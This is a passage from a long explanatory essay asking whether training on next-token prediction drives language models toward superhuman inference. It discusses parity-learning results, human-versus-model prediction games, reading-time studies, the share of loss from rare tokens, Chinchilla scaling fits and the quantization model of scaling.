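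In most of these runs, the error stayed near 50 percent for a long time and then fell suddenly. The networks weren't just finding the answer by luck, because then some runs should have succeeded almost immediately, and none did in a million trials. Barak and colleagues showed that the gradient differs slightly between the positions that matter and those that don't, and that training gradually amplifies the difference. In a simplified network that they could analyse mathematically, the error stayed at or above 49 percent for nearly all of the time before success. So a network can be learning even while its loss curve is flat. But the number of steps grew roughly as a power of the string's length, with an exponent proportional to the number of secret positions, and it grew even faster for longer strings. These results show that a network can learn a task that requires combining three or four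 unknown pieces at once, but they give no reason to expect that it could learn one that requires hundreds.

Showing the network intermediate results can make the task much easier. In another experiment, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used sets of small images, each containing a line that sloped up or down. The label for a set was the parity of the slopes. They trained one system on this label alone for 20,000 steps, and another on both the label and the slope in each image for 2,500 steps. The second system learned much faster, and the gap grew rapidly with the number of images per set, until the first system made no visible progress.

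Text often contains intermediate steps of this kind. If a document gives a running tally after each bit ("odd, odd, even"), each tally depends only on the previous one and the new bit, which is easy to learn. Printing the first prime before the second has the same effect, and so does writing out a proof line by line. A task may therefore give plenty of partial credit when the writer shows the working, even if it gives none when only the answer appears.

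### Which examples survive

The objection holds for the hash and the large primes. These examples still show that a predictor may need more intelligence than the writer, but they aren't evidence that training pushes real networks towards superhuman ability, because a slight improvement at these tasks doesn't lower a network's loss. Premise 1 is right in practice here, since only a predictor at or very near the optimum on those lines would need the ability.

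Premise 1 is wrong about the scientific papers, the medical notes and the inferences about writers. A model can fall far short of the optimal predictor on these texts and still lower its loss by becoming slightly better than the best human. The same is true of crafted text such as the rap verses, because even a rough prediction of where a verse is going lets a model assign the rhyme a higher probability.

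The theory of parities might seem to count against these examples too, since a scientific result can depend on several unknown facts at once. *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) extends the theory well beyond parities. It finds that, for a wide range of networks and loss functions, the gradient is nearly uninformative for any collection of possible rules in which the answer for one input reveals almost nothing about the answer for another. But the paper makes an exception for carefully tuned inputs. Researchers attacking LWE, a mathematical problem that several modern encryption schemes rely on, have found inputs that make the gradient more informative, and they can often construct them from less helpful ones.

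To see why the choice of inputs matters so much, suppose that a disease affects people who have exactly one of two independent inherited traits. If half the population has each trait, this is a parity, and knowing about one trait doesn't help a doctor predict the disease. If only a tenth of the population has each trait, 90 percent of people with the first trait fall ill, compared with 10 percent of those without it. The rule is the same in both populations, but in the second a network can learn about one trait at a time and lower its loss with each. Nobody designs medical records to help a network learn, but few of the facts in them are as evenly balanced as random bits, and most causes of disease have some effect on their own.

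Even if a model gets partial credit for partial understanding near the human level, it may not at every level above that. A model might go from 50 to 70 percent accuracy in predicting experimental results by using clues that each help separately, such as the sample size and what the authors evidently hoped to find. Getting to 90 percent might take a theory with a dozen parts that doesn't improve predictions until all of them are in place. Scientific theories aren't usually like that, since people discover them in pieces and test the pieces as they go. But nobody has measured how often reducing the remaining loss on a results section would require such a theory, so the argument from room for improvement is much stronger just above human ability than far above it.

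## Models that predict text better than people do

Both sides of the dispute talk about models passing human level but rarely say where human level lies on the loss scale. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *quick thoughts on language models*, objects that Yudkowsky's "mongo" example shows only that the limit of next-token prediction is far superhuman. People's loss is far above that limit, so a model can outdo them without coming near the optimum. Models became better than people at next-token prediction several years ago, when they were small and still wrote less coherently than people do.

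### Two guessing games

A widely cited estimate used to put people ahead of models at predicting text. In a 2020 presentation, Steve Omohundro gave humans a perplexity of about 12 and GPT-3 a perplexity of 20.5. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss in nats, so a predictor with a perplexity of 12 is as uncertain as if it had 12 equally likely continuations to choose from. The human figure was estimated rather than measured. It came from a 2017 study in which people rated how human some sentences seemed. The researchers fitted a curve to the ratings of a few weak models and extended it far beyond them to estimate a perplexity for humans.

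Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, rejected this estimate and tested people and models on the same text. In their first game, a player reads a passage from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, one token at a time, guessing the most likely next token and seeing the right answer before guessing again. Sixty people made 18,530 guesses and were right 29 percent of the time. GPT-3 was right 56 percent of the time, and GPT-Neo-125M, a model less than a thousandth of its size, did better than every player. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took roughly five hours, and still scored between 26 and 32 percent.

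Some of this gap exists because the players hadn't studied how the program splits words into tokens. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, about 62 percent of the total, the gap shrank considerably.

The first game doesn't measure loss, which depends on the probability a player gives to the right token. Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so the second game asked players to compare two tokens at a time. Suppose that only "door", "window" and "letter" can follow "She opened the". If you think "window" is half as likely as "door" and "letter" a quarter as likely, your probability for "door" must be 1/(1 + 0.5 + 0.25), or 57 percent. In general,

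*h*(*y*) = 1 / Σ *r*(*x*, *y*)

where *h*(*y*) is your probability for the right token *y*, *r*(*x*, *y*) is how many times as likely as *y* you think *x* is, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, including *y* itself.

Most of this sum comes from a few likely tokens. Shlegeris and colleagues therefore drew the alternatives from GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters (adjustable internal numbers), and corrected for how often the model would generate each one. In each round, a player saw the start of a web page and two candidates for the next token, one real and one from the model. The player estimated the probability that a given candidate was the real one, choosing from eleven options ranging from 1 to 99 percent. Fifty-four people took part, and the analysis used 1,640 comparisons covering 120 different tokens.

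With unweighted points, players who thought GPT-2 small's suggestions were as good as real text would have had reason to answer 50 percent every time, and the game would not have measured their own probabilities. The designers therefore weighted the points so that players scored best by reporting how likely they thought each token was in that context, whatever they believed about the model.

People's estimated perplexity was higher than the models', but the estimate is rough. It assumes that all players have the same probabilities in mind and play optimally, which the paper calls questionable. It also penalises people who understand the text but are bad at choosing between probabilities of 90 and 99 percent. However, the method tends to underestimate the loss of any predictor that differs a lot from GPT-2 small, which favours the human players.

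The paper concludes that people are consistently worse at next-token prediction than relatively small models such as GPT-Neo-1.3B and GPT-2-large. Three of its authors had made a stronger claim in an earlier forum post, *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, which reported that people lost the second game even to a two-layer toy model. Fabien Roger, one of the three, later commented that peer review had shown the original results to be "slightly overstated", and that he no longer thought the comparison with GPT-2 small was clear. He remained confident that people lose badly to the smallest base models in practical use, such as StableLM-1.6B. One reader's result fits this correction. Over 40 questions of the second game, the reader scored 747 points, against 755 for a 12-layer model the size of GPT-2 small and 866 for a 24-layer model.

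### How far from the optimum this happened

The games don't measure human loss precisely, but people did worse in them than models that were far from optimal. Shlegeris and colleagues also tested three of the models on the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, using passages the models had not trained on.

| Model | Right first guesses | Perplexity | Loss (nats per token) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
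| GPT-Neo-125M | 48% | 29.3 | 3.38 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 55% | 17.8 | 2.88 |
| GPT-J-6B | 58% | 12.5 | 2.52 |

The irreducible loss is the same for every model, and GPT-J's loss is about 0.85 nats lower than GPT-Neo-125M's. GPT-Neo-125M therefore had at least that much excess loss, even though it beat every player at the first game. The uncertainty in these perplexities is large, but the difference is almost the same on passages from the training set, where the uncertainty is much smaller. Even if practice could bring people up to the level of GPT-Neo-1.3B, which the paper says is possible for some, GPT-J's loss would still be about 0.36 nats lower than theirs.

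All of these models date from 2019 to 2021, and their age strengthens this part of the case. Even in 2021, a model did not have to be a nearly perfect predictor of text to predict it better than people do.

### Whether the contest was fair

The first commenter on the forum post pointed out that when people call the Go program AlphaGo superhuman, they are comparing it with the best players from a large population, who trained for years. Nobody has trained for years at guessing tokens. Someone guessed in reply that the best humans would still do worse than GPT-3, but was unsure about GPT-2. The results from the seven players who practised for five hours don't settle this, because we couldn't learn much about the best Go players from people who had played for five hours either.

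A reader called Jacob made a more fundamental objection, arguing that the human brain learns largely by predicting what it will sense next, so it probably contains circuits that predict language very well. The game measures those circuits only indirectly, because a player has to read a screen, turn a vague expectation into an explicit probability and click on it, all with very little practice. Jacob said that an equal contest would require connecting the language model to a robot that plays the game through a camera and a mouse. He thought people were probably at least as good as the models of the time at predicting the next token, because people were better at reading, writing and mathematics, and he believed those abilities came from prediction.

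Another reader, Jay, answered that calculators can't read a question off a page, yet nobody denies that they are better than people at arithmetic. This is a good reply if we want to know what machines can do. It doesn't address Jacob's claim about what the brain can do internally, and Jay said he had no view on that. However, Jacob's evidence for the claim is weak, because a person may be good at mathematics for reasons that have little to do with predicting web pages.

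Another commenter suggested how both observations could be true. A predictor must get right some things that hardly matter in life, such as which of several equivalent wordings a writer will choose, as well as things that matter a great deal, such as what the writer is trying to say. People might be much worse than GPT-3 at predicting the unimportant things and much better at predicting the important ones. If the loss depends mostly on the unimportant things, people could understand the text better than GPT-3 without any circuit in the brain having a lower loss.

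Matthew Barnett, also in the comments, thought the post was misleading when it called the models "wildly superhuman at language modeling". He compared training a language model to training a robot to play tennis by having it imitate human players. Most people would say the robot had reached human level when it could play as well as a human, not when it could predict a player's next muscle movement better than a human. He proposed that a language model reaches human level when judges can no longer tell its long texts from real ones.

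The authors replied that they were comparing people and models on the measure the models were trained to improve, not on the quality of their writing. In the same discussion, a reader called Rohin pointed out a problem with using imitation of human text as the standard. If the task is to produce exactly what humans produce, humans are perfect at it by definition and no machine could be superhuman.

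Shlegeris and colleagues chose loss, which is the right measure for Yudkowsky's argument because models are trained to lower it. Their result also supports his observation that predicting text is harder than writing it. The players could write fluently, yet they correctly guessed fewer than a third of the tokens in other people's writing. As the paper explains, a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to give suitable probabilities to all of them.

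### What the models know that readers don't

Psychologists found the same difference when they used language models to study reading. People read predictable words faster, so researchers compare the time a reader spends on each word with the word's surprisal, which is a model's loss on that word. For years, models that predicted text better also explained reading times better. Oh and Linzen (2026), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, report that this relationship reversed in studies from about 2022 onward. They show the reversal in two datasets, one of how quickly people pressed a key to reveal each word of stories and articles, and one of people's eye movements as they read newspaper editorials. In both, as models get better at prediction, their fit to reading times improves up to a point and then gets worse.

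Their explanation is that current models predict text much better than readers do. They attribute this to more training data, better long-term memory of that data, and better short-term memory of the text being read. An English-speaking child typically encounters at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while the Llama 3 models trained on as many as 15 trillion. Many readers can't complete "Elvis Presley was born in the city of" with "Tupelo", because they never learned the fact or have forgotten it. Models also have access to every earlier word in a long text, so they can predict a minor character's return in a Russian novel better than readers can.

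Several findings support this account. Models predict proper names much better than readers do, and the gap grows with model size. Some training on biology or physics textbooks makes a model better at predicting how experts in those fields read, but too much makes it worse. When a passage repeats, models give the repeated words probabilities near one, while people predict them less accurately. People also struggle at "ate" in "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt", but models show little of this difficulty. Limiting a model's access to earlier words often brings its predictions closer to human reading times. Oh and Linzen call the existing evidence observational and preliminary, since most of it comes from ordinary texts that weren't designed to test memory.

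Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, propose a rival explanation of the reading times, in which reading speed mostly follows simple statistics such as how common a word is and how often it follows the word before it. The eyes usually leave a word in under 250 milliseconds, probably too soon for the reader to have fully taken in everything that came before. Michaelov and Levy compared reading times with the predictions of ten Pythia models at different points in training. The match was generally best at the point where the models' predictions most resembled these simple statistics, which earlier work had placed at about two billion training tokens.

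Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, found that predictions from the middle layers of large models fit human data at least as well as those of small models. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) notes that Kuribayashi and colleagues picked the best layer separately for each dataset and tested it on the same data, which may overstate the fit. If either account is right, reading times reflect a reader's first quick expectations rather than the best predictions a person could make, so we can't use them to place human performance on the loss scale, and the guessing games remain more direct evidence for that.

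### Human-level loss and human-level ability

A model has human-level loss when its average loss equals a person's. It has a human-level range of abilities when it can do whatever a person can do with the text, including following an argument or solving a problem in it. A model can have human-level loss without this range of abilities, because small advantages on many tokens can make up for large disadvantages on a few.

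In a made-up passage of 100 tokens, two depend on reasoning. A person has a loss of 3.5 nats on each ordinary token and 0.5 on each reasoning token. A model has a loss of 3.0 on each ordinary token and 5.0 on each reasoning token. The person's average loss is 3.44 nats and the model's is 3.04, so the model is the better predictor overall, even though it gives the correct token a probability below 1 percent in both places that depend on reasoning.

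The small models in the guessing games seem to have been in roughly this position. They predicted text better than people but wrote less coherently, and Shlegeris and colleagues mention that some people still did better than the models at competition mathematics. The advantages Oh and Linzen describe are also mostly advantages of memory. Someone with a search engine could find Elvis's birthplace, and someone with time to turn back the pages could find the minor character. Recalling such things instantly is superhuman in a sense, but it isn't the kind of superhuman inference needed to predict experiments. This supports the critics' claim that average loss can fall below the human level without superhuman thought. But these models were only slightly past the human level, so the evidence doesn't show that models stay weak at reasoning as their loss falls further.

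The distinction also complicates the argument from room for improvement, which depends on ability being a single quantity that rises past the human level. A network with exactly human abilities could still reduce its loss a lot, but much of that reduction could come from learning more names, remembering the text exactly and judging more accurately which wordings are common. Training would then make the network better than people at prediction without improving its reasoning. Whether its reasoning also improves depends partly on how much of the remaining loss falls on tokens that require reasoning to predict.

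## How much loss a rare, hard token is worth

Premise 4 of the objection is that the tokens only superhuman inference could predict are too rare to shape what a network learns. None of the critics quoted so far estimated how rare these tokens are or how much they contribute to the loss. Rough estimates are easy to make, and they support the premise much better for some kinds of token than for others.

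### The utility of a skill

Training rewards a skill according to how many tokens it helps with and how much it helps on each. The utility of a skill is therefore

*u* = *f* × *g*

where *f* is the share of all tokens on which the skill helps and *g* is the average number of nats it saves on each of them. Suppose that a skill helps with one token in a million and saves 5 nats there, which is enough to raise the probability of the right token from 0.6 percent to about 90 percent. Its utility is 0.000005 nats per token.

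How much a theory reduces the loss depends on what the network can already do. In the case notes about the bat farmer, a network that expects fevers to follow coughs has already removed part of the loss, so a theory of the disease can remove only the rest. If the surface rule removes 4 of the 5 nats, the theory's utility falls to 0.000001. A shallow heuristic can therefore remove most of the reward for deeper inference, even if it never predicts as well.

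*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) proves that a similar product determines what a simple network should learn. The network learns many tasks at once but has room for only *N* features. It does best by keeping the *N* features with the highest product of task frequency and feature strength, so a rare feature can displace a common one if it helps enough when it is needed. The theorem supports the definition, but it doesn't give figures for language because the network is linear and its error is measured in squared distance instead of nats.

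### Comparison with the excess loss

To judge whether 0.000005 nats is small, we need an estimate of the excess loss. The best-known formula comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

*L* = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 estimates the irreducible loss. The term with *N* is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the term with *D* is the loss due to its limited training. The paper also introduced Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula puts Chinchilla's loss about 0.25 nats above the irreducible loss, so the skill is worth about one fifty-thousandth of that excess.

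This fit is now mostly of historical interest. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a figure in the 2022 paper and refitted the formula. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding the published exponents had made the fit worse.

| Fit | Irreducible loss | Due to limited size | Due to limited training | Excess loss | Skill's share of the excess |
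| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022, as published | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 0.25 | 1/49,000 |
| 2022, before rounding | 1.69 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 0.23 | 1/45,000 |
| 2024 re-estimate | 1.82 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 0.16 | 1/31,000 |

Even the re-estimate is rough. The standard error of its irreducible loss is 0.03 nats, 6,000 times the utility of the skill. The formula was also fitted to training runs with models of up to about 16 billion parameters and at most 500 billion tokens, so the figures for Chinchilla are extrapolations.

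Such extrapolations can be far off. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) used four published sets of training runs to find other versions of the formula that fit the data at least as well as the one the standard method returns. When these versions were extended to 300 times the largest amount of computation in the data, their estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146. In a test described in *Meta Models* (2026), a Chinchilla-type formula fitted to 81 smaller runs missed the losses of seven larger ones by 0.149 nats on average, which is nearly as large as the whole excess loss in the re-estimate. The team that trained those models had made its own forecast, which missed by only 0.018 nats, so better methods exist, but a good forecast of total loss doesn't tell us how much of it is irreducible.

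The skill's share of the excess loss is small despite this uncertainty. Even if the true excess loss were ten times smaller than the re-estimate, the skill would account for only about one part in 3,000 of it.

The fitted constant may, however, include some of the disputed loss. The method infers the constant from how loss falls as models and datasets grow. If no model in the sample made any progress on factoring large numbers, loss on those tokens was the same at every size, so the method counts it as irreducible, even though the optimal predictor would remove it. The 0.16 nats therefore include only the loss that networks have begun to remove, and the full excess may be larger if there are hard tokens on which partial progress doesn't lower the loss.

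### A million examples

A skill that helps with one token in a million helps with about 1.4 million of Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens, which is more than the number of patients a doctor sees in a career. Each training step averaged the gradient over 1.5 million tokens at first and 3 million later, so a typical step would have included between one and three of these tokens.

The utility is tiny because the loss is an average over all the text, and that average doesn't show how many examples a network has had to learn from. So the share of loss alone can't support Premise 4. The premise also requires that a network can't learn from a few examples per step when millions of other tokens are pushing its weights in other directions. Whether that's true depends on the size of the network and on how much the updates for common tokens overwrite what it learned from rare ones.

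The premise is more plausible for much rarer skills. A skill needed for one token in a billion would still have 1,400 examples in Chinchilla's training data, but one needed for one token in a trillion would have only one or two. A theory that explains a single disease, recorded in a handful of case notes, may be needed almost that rarely. The network might still learn the theory from other texts, or by combining things it learned elsewhere, but it would learn very little of it from the case notes.

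### Where the loss lies

Chung and Kim (2025), in *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*, trained small models on web text and measured how much of their loss came from each word. The 2,500 most frequent words accounted for nearly three quarters of the loss, mainly because they also made up about three quarters of the text.

Chung and Kim also showed that the average loss can improve while the loss on rare words gets much worse. Enlarging the vocabulary from 24,000 to 196,000 tokens lowered the loss on the 2,500 frequent words by roughly 0.1 nats per word. The loss on the rarest 20,000 words rose from 11.2 to 13.4 nats, yet the overall loss fell from 3.18 to 3.14. Premise 4 leads us to expect this kind of trade-off.

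Larger models didn't make the same trade. They improved mostly on the less frequent words. Among the Pythia models that Chung and Kim compared, the total loss fell from 4.32 nats with 160 million parameters to 2.26 with 6.9 billion, while the frequent words' share of it rose from roughly 48 percent to almost 70 percent. These figures imply that the frequent words' contribution fell from about 2.1 nats to 1.6, and that of all other words from about 2.2 to 0.7. Nearly all of the difference in improvement between the two groups arose between 160 million and 1 billion parameters, and after that both improved at about the same rate. Chung and Kim interpret the rising share differently, as a sign that larger models, too, improve mainly on frequent words and in effect ignore rare ones.

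A frequent word can also be a hard token. In "The drug did not reduce mortality", the word "not" depends on the science, and it is one of the most common words in English. Measurements by word frequency can't separate that "not" from the thousands that grammar or habit makes easy to predict. They show that most of the loss is on common words, but not how much of that loss could be removed only by better inference.

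*Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) compares two models on 4 billion tokens that neither had trained on. The models had started training with different scales of random weights. The better model's lead came from a minority of tokens, and on most of the rest its loss was about the same or slightly higher. When the researchers sorted tokens into ten groups by the two models' average loss, the gains were largest on moderately to highly difficult tokens. The hardest tokens were mostly noisy fragments and rare symbols that neither model could predict. The paper describes the tokens that improved as requiring reasoning and the use of context. That may be right, but a moderately difficult token could also be a name that the models had only partly memorized.

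A small fall in average loss can therefore conceal a large change on a few tokens. If the average drops by 0.01 nats, the loss might have fallen slightly on every token, or by 5 nats on one token in 500. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) tracks individual tokens across more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. It attributes the smooth curve of the total loss mainly to how many tokens the models learn at each stage, and much less to the shape of each token's curve. To find out whether a model has learned a rare skill, we have to test it on the tokens that require it.

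### Many rare tokens, one skill

A skill's *f* counts every token on which it helps, but the calculation so far assumed that each skill helps on only one kind of hard token. Critics who point to the rarity of each kind overlook that one skill can help on many. If the same inference saves 5 nats per token on a thousand kinds of token, and each kind makes up one millionth of the text, then *f* is one in a thousand and the utility is 0.005 nats. That is about 2 percent of the excess loss in the 2022 fit and about 3 percent in the re-estimate, and Chinchilla's training text would contain 1.4 billion examples.

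Huang and colleagues' theorem shows the same effect. They assume that no two tasks share a feature, but their formula for the loss adds up the contributions of all the tasks. If we instead let many tasks use the same feature, the feature's utility is the sum of its utilities in those tasks.

Addition is an example. Gwern (2020), in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay about GPT-3, argued that a network could memorise tens of thousands of sums in the space it would need for a general method of adding. Memorising is therefore easier on a small dataset, but it stops working at the scale of the Internet because there are too many sums to store. There are 810,000 ways to add one three-digit number to another. If such sums made up a millionth of Chinchilla's training text, each would appear fewer than twice on average. Memorising them would rarely help the model predict the next one, while a method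 of adding would help with all of them.

Counting hard tokens can also understate a skill's use. In *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out that a network learns both to predict each token and to use it as context for later ones, but a token's own loss reflects only how well the network predicts it. They replaced about a tenth of the training tokens, either only as prediction targets or only as context. Compared with random tokens, wrong tokens that fitted the preceding text did less damage as targets but more as context. A token's own loss is therefore a poor measure of everything a network learns from it. In medical notes, for instance, the name of a disease may appear once, but a network that knows what the disease does can better predict the test results and treatments that follow.

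This reply helps only to the extent that the hard tokens share a skill. A method for factoring 600-digit numbers would help with very little except factoring, and a method for inverting one hash function wouldn't help predict the result of a drug trial. The hard tokens in results sections are more likely to share skills. Judging whether a sample is large enough to show an effect, or whether two claims can both be true, helps with papers in every field and also with court reports and arguments about football.

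A reader of Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* made a similar distinction about long tasks on which a model gets 1 percent of the steps wrong. Each of those steps might require something different, or the model might fail at all of them because it lacks one capability. A single improvement could fix all the errors in the second case but only a few in the first. We can't tell from the measurements of loss by word or by difficulty which case is more common in text.

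Even a shared skill may be used mostly at an ordinary level. Suppose text often requires combining three facts and very rarely requires combining thirty. Training on the frequent cases strongly favors learning to combine three. Going from three to thirty lowers the loss only on tokens that need more than three, and those may be as rare as critics say. The fact that many tokens use the same skill is therefore a strong reason to expect good general reasoning from text, but a weaker reason to expect reasoning far beyond what people do. It helps most when the same improvement makes a network more reliable on easy cases and more capable on hard ones, because the easy cases then also train the ability that the hard ones need.

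### Whether the last reductions are the deepest

Gwern went further and argued that the last reductions in loss require the deepest abilities. Gwern tracks a network's loss during training in bits per character (a bit is 0.69 nats). Random guessing gives a loss of 8 bits. Learning how often each letter and space occurs lowers the loss to around 5 bits, and learning to spell lowers it to 3 or 4. Once the network learns which words belong together, the loss drops below 3, and at about 2 bits its sentences begin to make sense.

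After that, the remaining errors add very little to the loss, although a person would notice them at once. Gwern's example is "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream." A network that can't tell whether to write "he" or "she" loses one bit, or about 0.014 bits per character over the sentence's 73 characters. Describing a character as alive and then as dead ten sentences later adds even less on average. Gwern concluded that "the last bits are deepest", because a network that has learned all the easy patterns can improve only by learning causes, logic and what other people know.

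Gwern supported this by comparing models with people, whose loss he put at about 0.7 bits per character, well below that of the models of the time. The gap between the models and people would then have to include everything the models failed to understand. But in guessing games run by Shlegeris and colleagues, people did worse than models much smaller than GPT-3, which casts doubt on this comparison. Gwern also wrote of a model that predicts as well as a person on every string. Such a model would be impressive, but a model can match a person's average loss without doing so on every string.

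The pronoun example shows that some deep errors add little to the loss, but not that most errors that add little are deep. Suppose there are ten million obscure facts, each of which helps with one token in a billion and lowers the loss on that token by 5 nats. Together they would lower the average loss by 0.05 nats per token, about a third of the excess loss in the re-estimate. It would take ten thousand separate skills like the one in the first example to lower it as much. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a network could lower its loss for a long time by learning birthplaces, product codes and the favourite phrases of individual authors. Gwern listed this among the reasons for doubt, imagining a model that absorbs more and more facts "without ever ascending to the higher planes of cognition". He thought GPT-3's success had largely resolved such doubts.

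A small fall in loss can accompany a large gain in ability. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* compares Chinchilla with an earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla used the same amount of computation but had a quarter of the parameters and trained on over four times as much text. On a standard set of Wikipedia articles, its perplexity was 7.16 against Gopher's 7.75, a difference in loss of only 0.08 nats. Yet it scored 67.6 percent on a broad set of exam questions, against Gopher's 60.0, and 82.3 percent on reading questions written for high-school students, against Gopher's 71.6. The reading questions supply the passage, so better recall of facts is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

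The same comparison also partly supports the doubt. Of the 57 exam subjects, Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on only four, including college mathematics and formal logic. On another collection of tasks, it did worse at mathematical induction and at judging logical arguments. Two models can't settle the matter, especially since they differ in size as well as in loss. But if the last reductions in loss mainly required deeper reasoning, we would expect formal reasoning to improve. Oh and Linzen found that larger models outpredict human readers on proper names by a wider margin, which also suggests that much of the gain comes from memory.

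Small reductions in loss may still matter a great deal to the people who use a model. Interconnects points out that on a task with 1,000 steps that must all be right, raising the reliability of each step from 99.9 to 99.99 percent raises the chance of success from 37 to 90 percent, though it saves only 0.0009 nats per step. Gwern similarly compared the last bits to the few decisions that determine the course of a person's life. But training responds to how many nats a change saves, not to how useful the change is to us.

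Gwern's argument is also somewhat at odds with the argument from shared skills. If one kind of inference helps predict a thousand kinds of token, a network should learn it long before the last reductions in loss. Those last reductions would then come from learning things with no wider use, such as single facts, authors' quirks and theories that explain only one disease. A widely useful skill could still come late if only a large network has the capacity for it, or if learning half of it doesn't reduce loss.

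## When a finite network learns a rare task

Premise 4 requires that updates from all the other tokens stop a network from learning a rare skill, even if it trains on over a million examples of that skill. Whether they do depends on the network's size, how often the skill helps, and how hard the skill is to learn. Researchers have studied size and frequency in detail, both in theory and by planting rare tasks in ordinary training text, but they know much less about difficulty.

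### Learning the most used skills first

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed a simple account of what networks learn as they grow. They assume that text prediction breaks up into a very large number of separate skills, which they call quanta. A network either has a skill or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently used skills first. In the simplest version, each token depends on one skill. If we rank the skills from the most used to the least used, the *k*th one helps on a share of tokens

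*f*ₖ = *C* / *k*^(1+α)

where *C* makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose that every skill saves *g* nats whenever it helps. A network with the first *n* skills then loses *g* nats on each token that needs a later one, so its excess loss is

*g* × (*f*ₙ₊₁ + *f*ₙ₊₂ + …) ≈ (*gC*/α) × *n*^(−α)

The approximation replaces the sum with an integral. The network learns each skill all at once, but there are so many skills that the total loss follows a smooth power law. If all skills take up about the same room in the network, *n* is proportional to the number of parameters, and the loss follows the same power law in the number of parameters. The formula in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* has a term of this form, with an exponent of 0.34.

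If the account is right, this exponent determines how the rarest skill a network learns depends on its size. The frequency of that skill falls as *n*^(−1.34), so a network ten times larger would learn skills about 22 times rarer, and one about 170 times larger would learn skills a thousand times rarer.

If a network needs some minimum number of examples to learn a skill, then a thousand times more text lets it learn skills a thousand times rarer. On this account, the excess loss should also fall as a power of the amount of text, with an exponent of 0.34/1.34, or about 0.25. The 2022 formula's exponent is close, at 0.28, but Besiroglu and colleagues re-estimated it at about 0.37, so the agreement may be a product of the original fit.

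Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data made up of many small parity problems, some much more common than others. The network learned each one abruptly, the common ones first, while the average loss fell smoothly. They also grouped tokens from real text by how each token would change a language model's weights, and tentatively found that the group sizes roughly followed the expected power law.

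### Single tokens learned in steps

*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* supplies a more direct test on real text. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* follows the loss on individual tokens while a model with 1.5 billion parameters trains on 300 billion tokens. The loss on a typical token stays high for a while, drops over a fairly short period and then levels off. The paper describes this with an S-shaped curve:

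loss at step *t* = final loss + Δ × [1 − σ(λ(*t* − τ))]

Here σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1, Δ is the size of the drop, λ is its sharpness and τ is the step at its centre. The median drop is 0.8 nats, so the model slightly more than doubles the probability it gives to the right token.

Tokens differ mainly in when the drop happens. After the researchers lined up the drops by their centres, the average curve for code had almost exactly the same shape as the curves for web pages and mathematics. The drop times follow a power law, with many tokens dropping early and progressively fewer dropping later. In the examples the paper compares across three training runs with different random seeds, the same token dropped at about the same point each time, so the timing depends mostly on the token and its context.

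The order in which the loss drops fits the idea that networks learn common patterns first. On average, the loss drops on frequent tokens before rare ones, and on tokens predictable from a few preceding words before those that need hundreds. Books, papers and general web text come early, mathematics and factual knowledge in the middle, and explicit reasoning, questions with answers, and code last.

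These results support the quantization model's view that a smooth loss curve is made up of many small steps, but they don't confirm that each step is a new skill. The loss on a token may drop because the model has learned a fact, a phrase or a general method. The loss curves for individual tokens are also noisy, and some go up as well as down. The researchers use the S-shaped curve as a convenient way to locate the main drop and don't claim that learning follows it exactly.

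The loss on some tokens hadn't dropped by the end of the run. A supporter of premise 4 would expect these to include the tokens that need superhuman inference, and would expect the loss on those to stay high. Someone who rejects the premise would expect it to drop later, or in a larger model. We can't tell which is right from the loss curve of a single run, because an unlearned token looks the same in both cases.

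### Which features a network keeps

The 2022 formula suggests that a small network can't make up for its size just by training longer. According to the formula, a model with a billion parameters would stay 0.35 nats above the irreducible loss even with unlimited text, while Chinchilla came within about 0.25 nats on 1.4 trillion tokens. The smaller model would therefore never learn to predict some part of the text. Huang and colleagues begin from a similar argument, though they warn that the power law may not hold for unlimited data. They then ask which part the smaller model misses, and why.

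In their theorem about frequency and strength, each feature is a direction in the input, and a network of width *N* can track *N* features. A feature's strength is how much tracking it reduces the squared error on its task, and its utility is its strength multiplied by the task's frequency. The best network tracks the *N* features with the highest utility.

Suppose a common task makes up 99 percent of the examples and has two features, one strong and one weak. A rare task makes up the other 1 percent and has a single feature, stronger than either of the common task's features.

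| Feature | Share of examples | Strength | Utility | At width 2 | At width 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common task, strong feature | 99% | 1.0 | 0.990 | Kept | Kept |
| Common task, weak feature | 99% | 0.1 | 0.099 | Kept | Kept |
| Rare task, only feature | 1% | 4.0 | 0.040 | Dropped | Kept |

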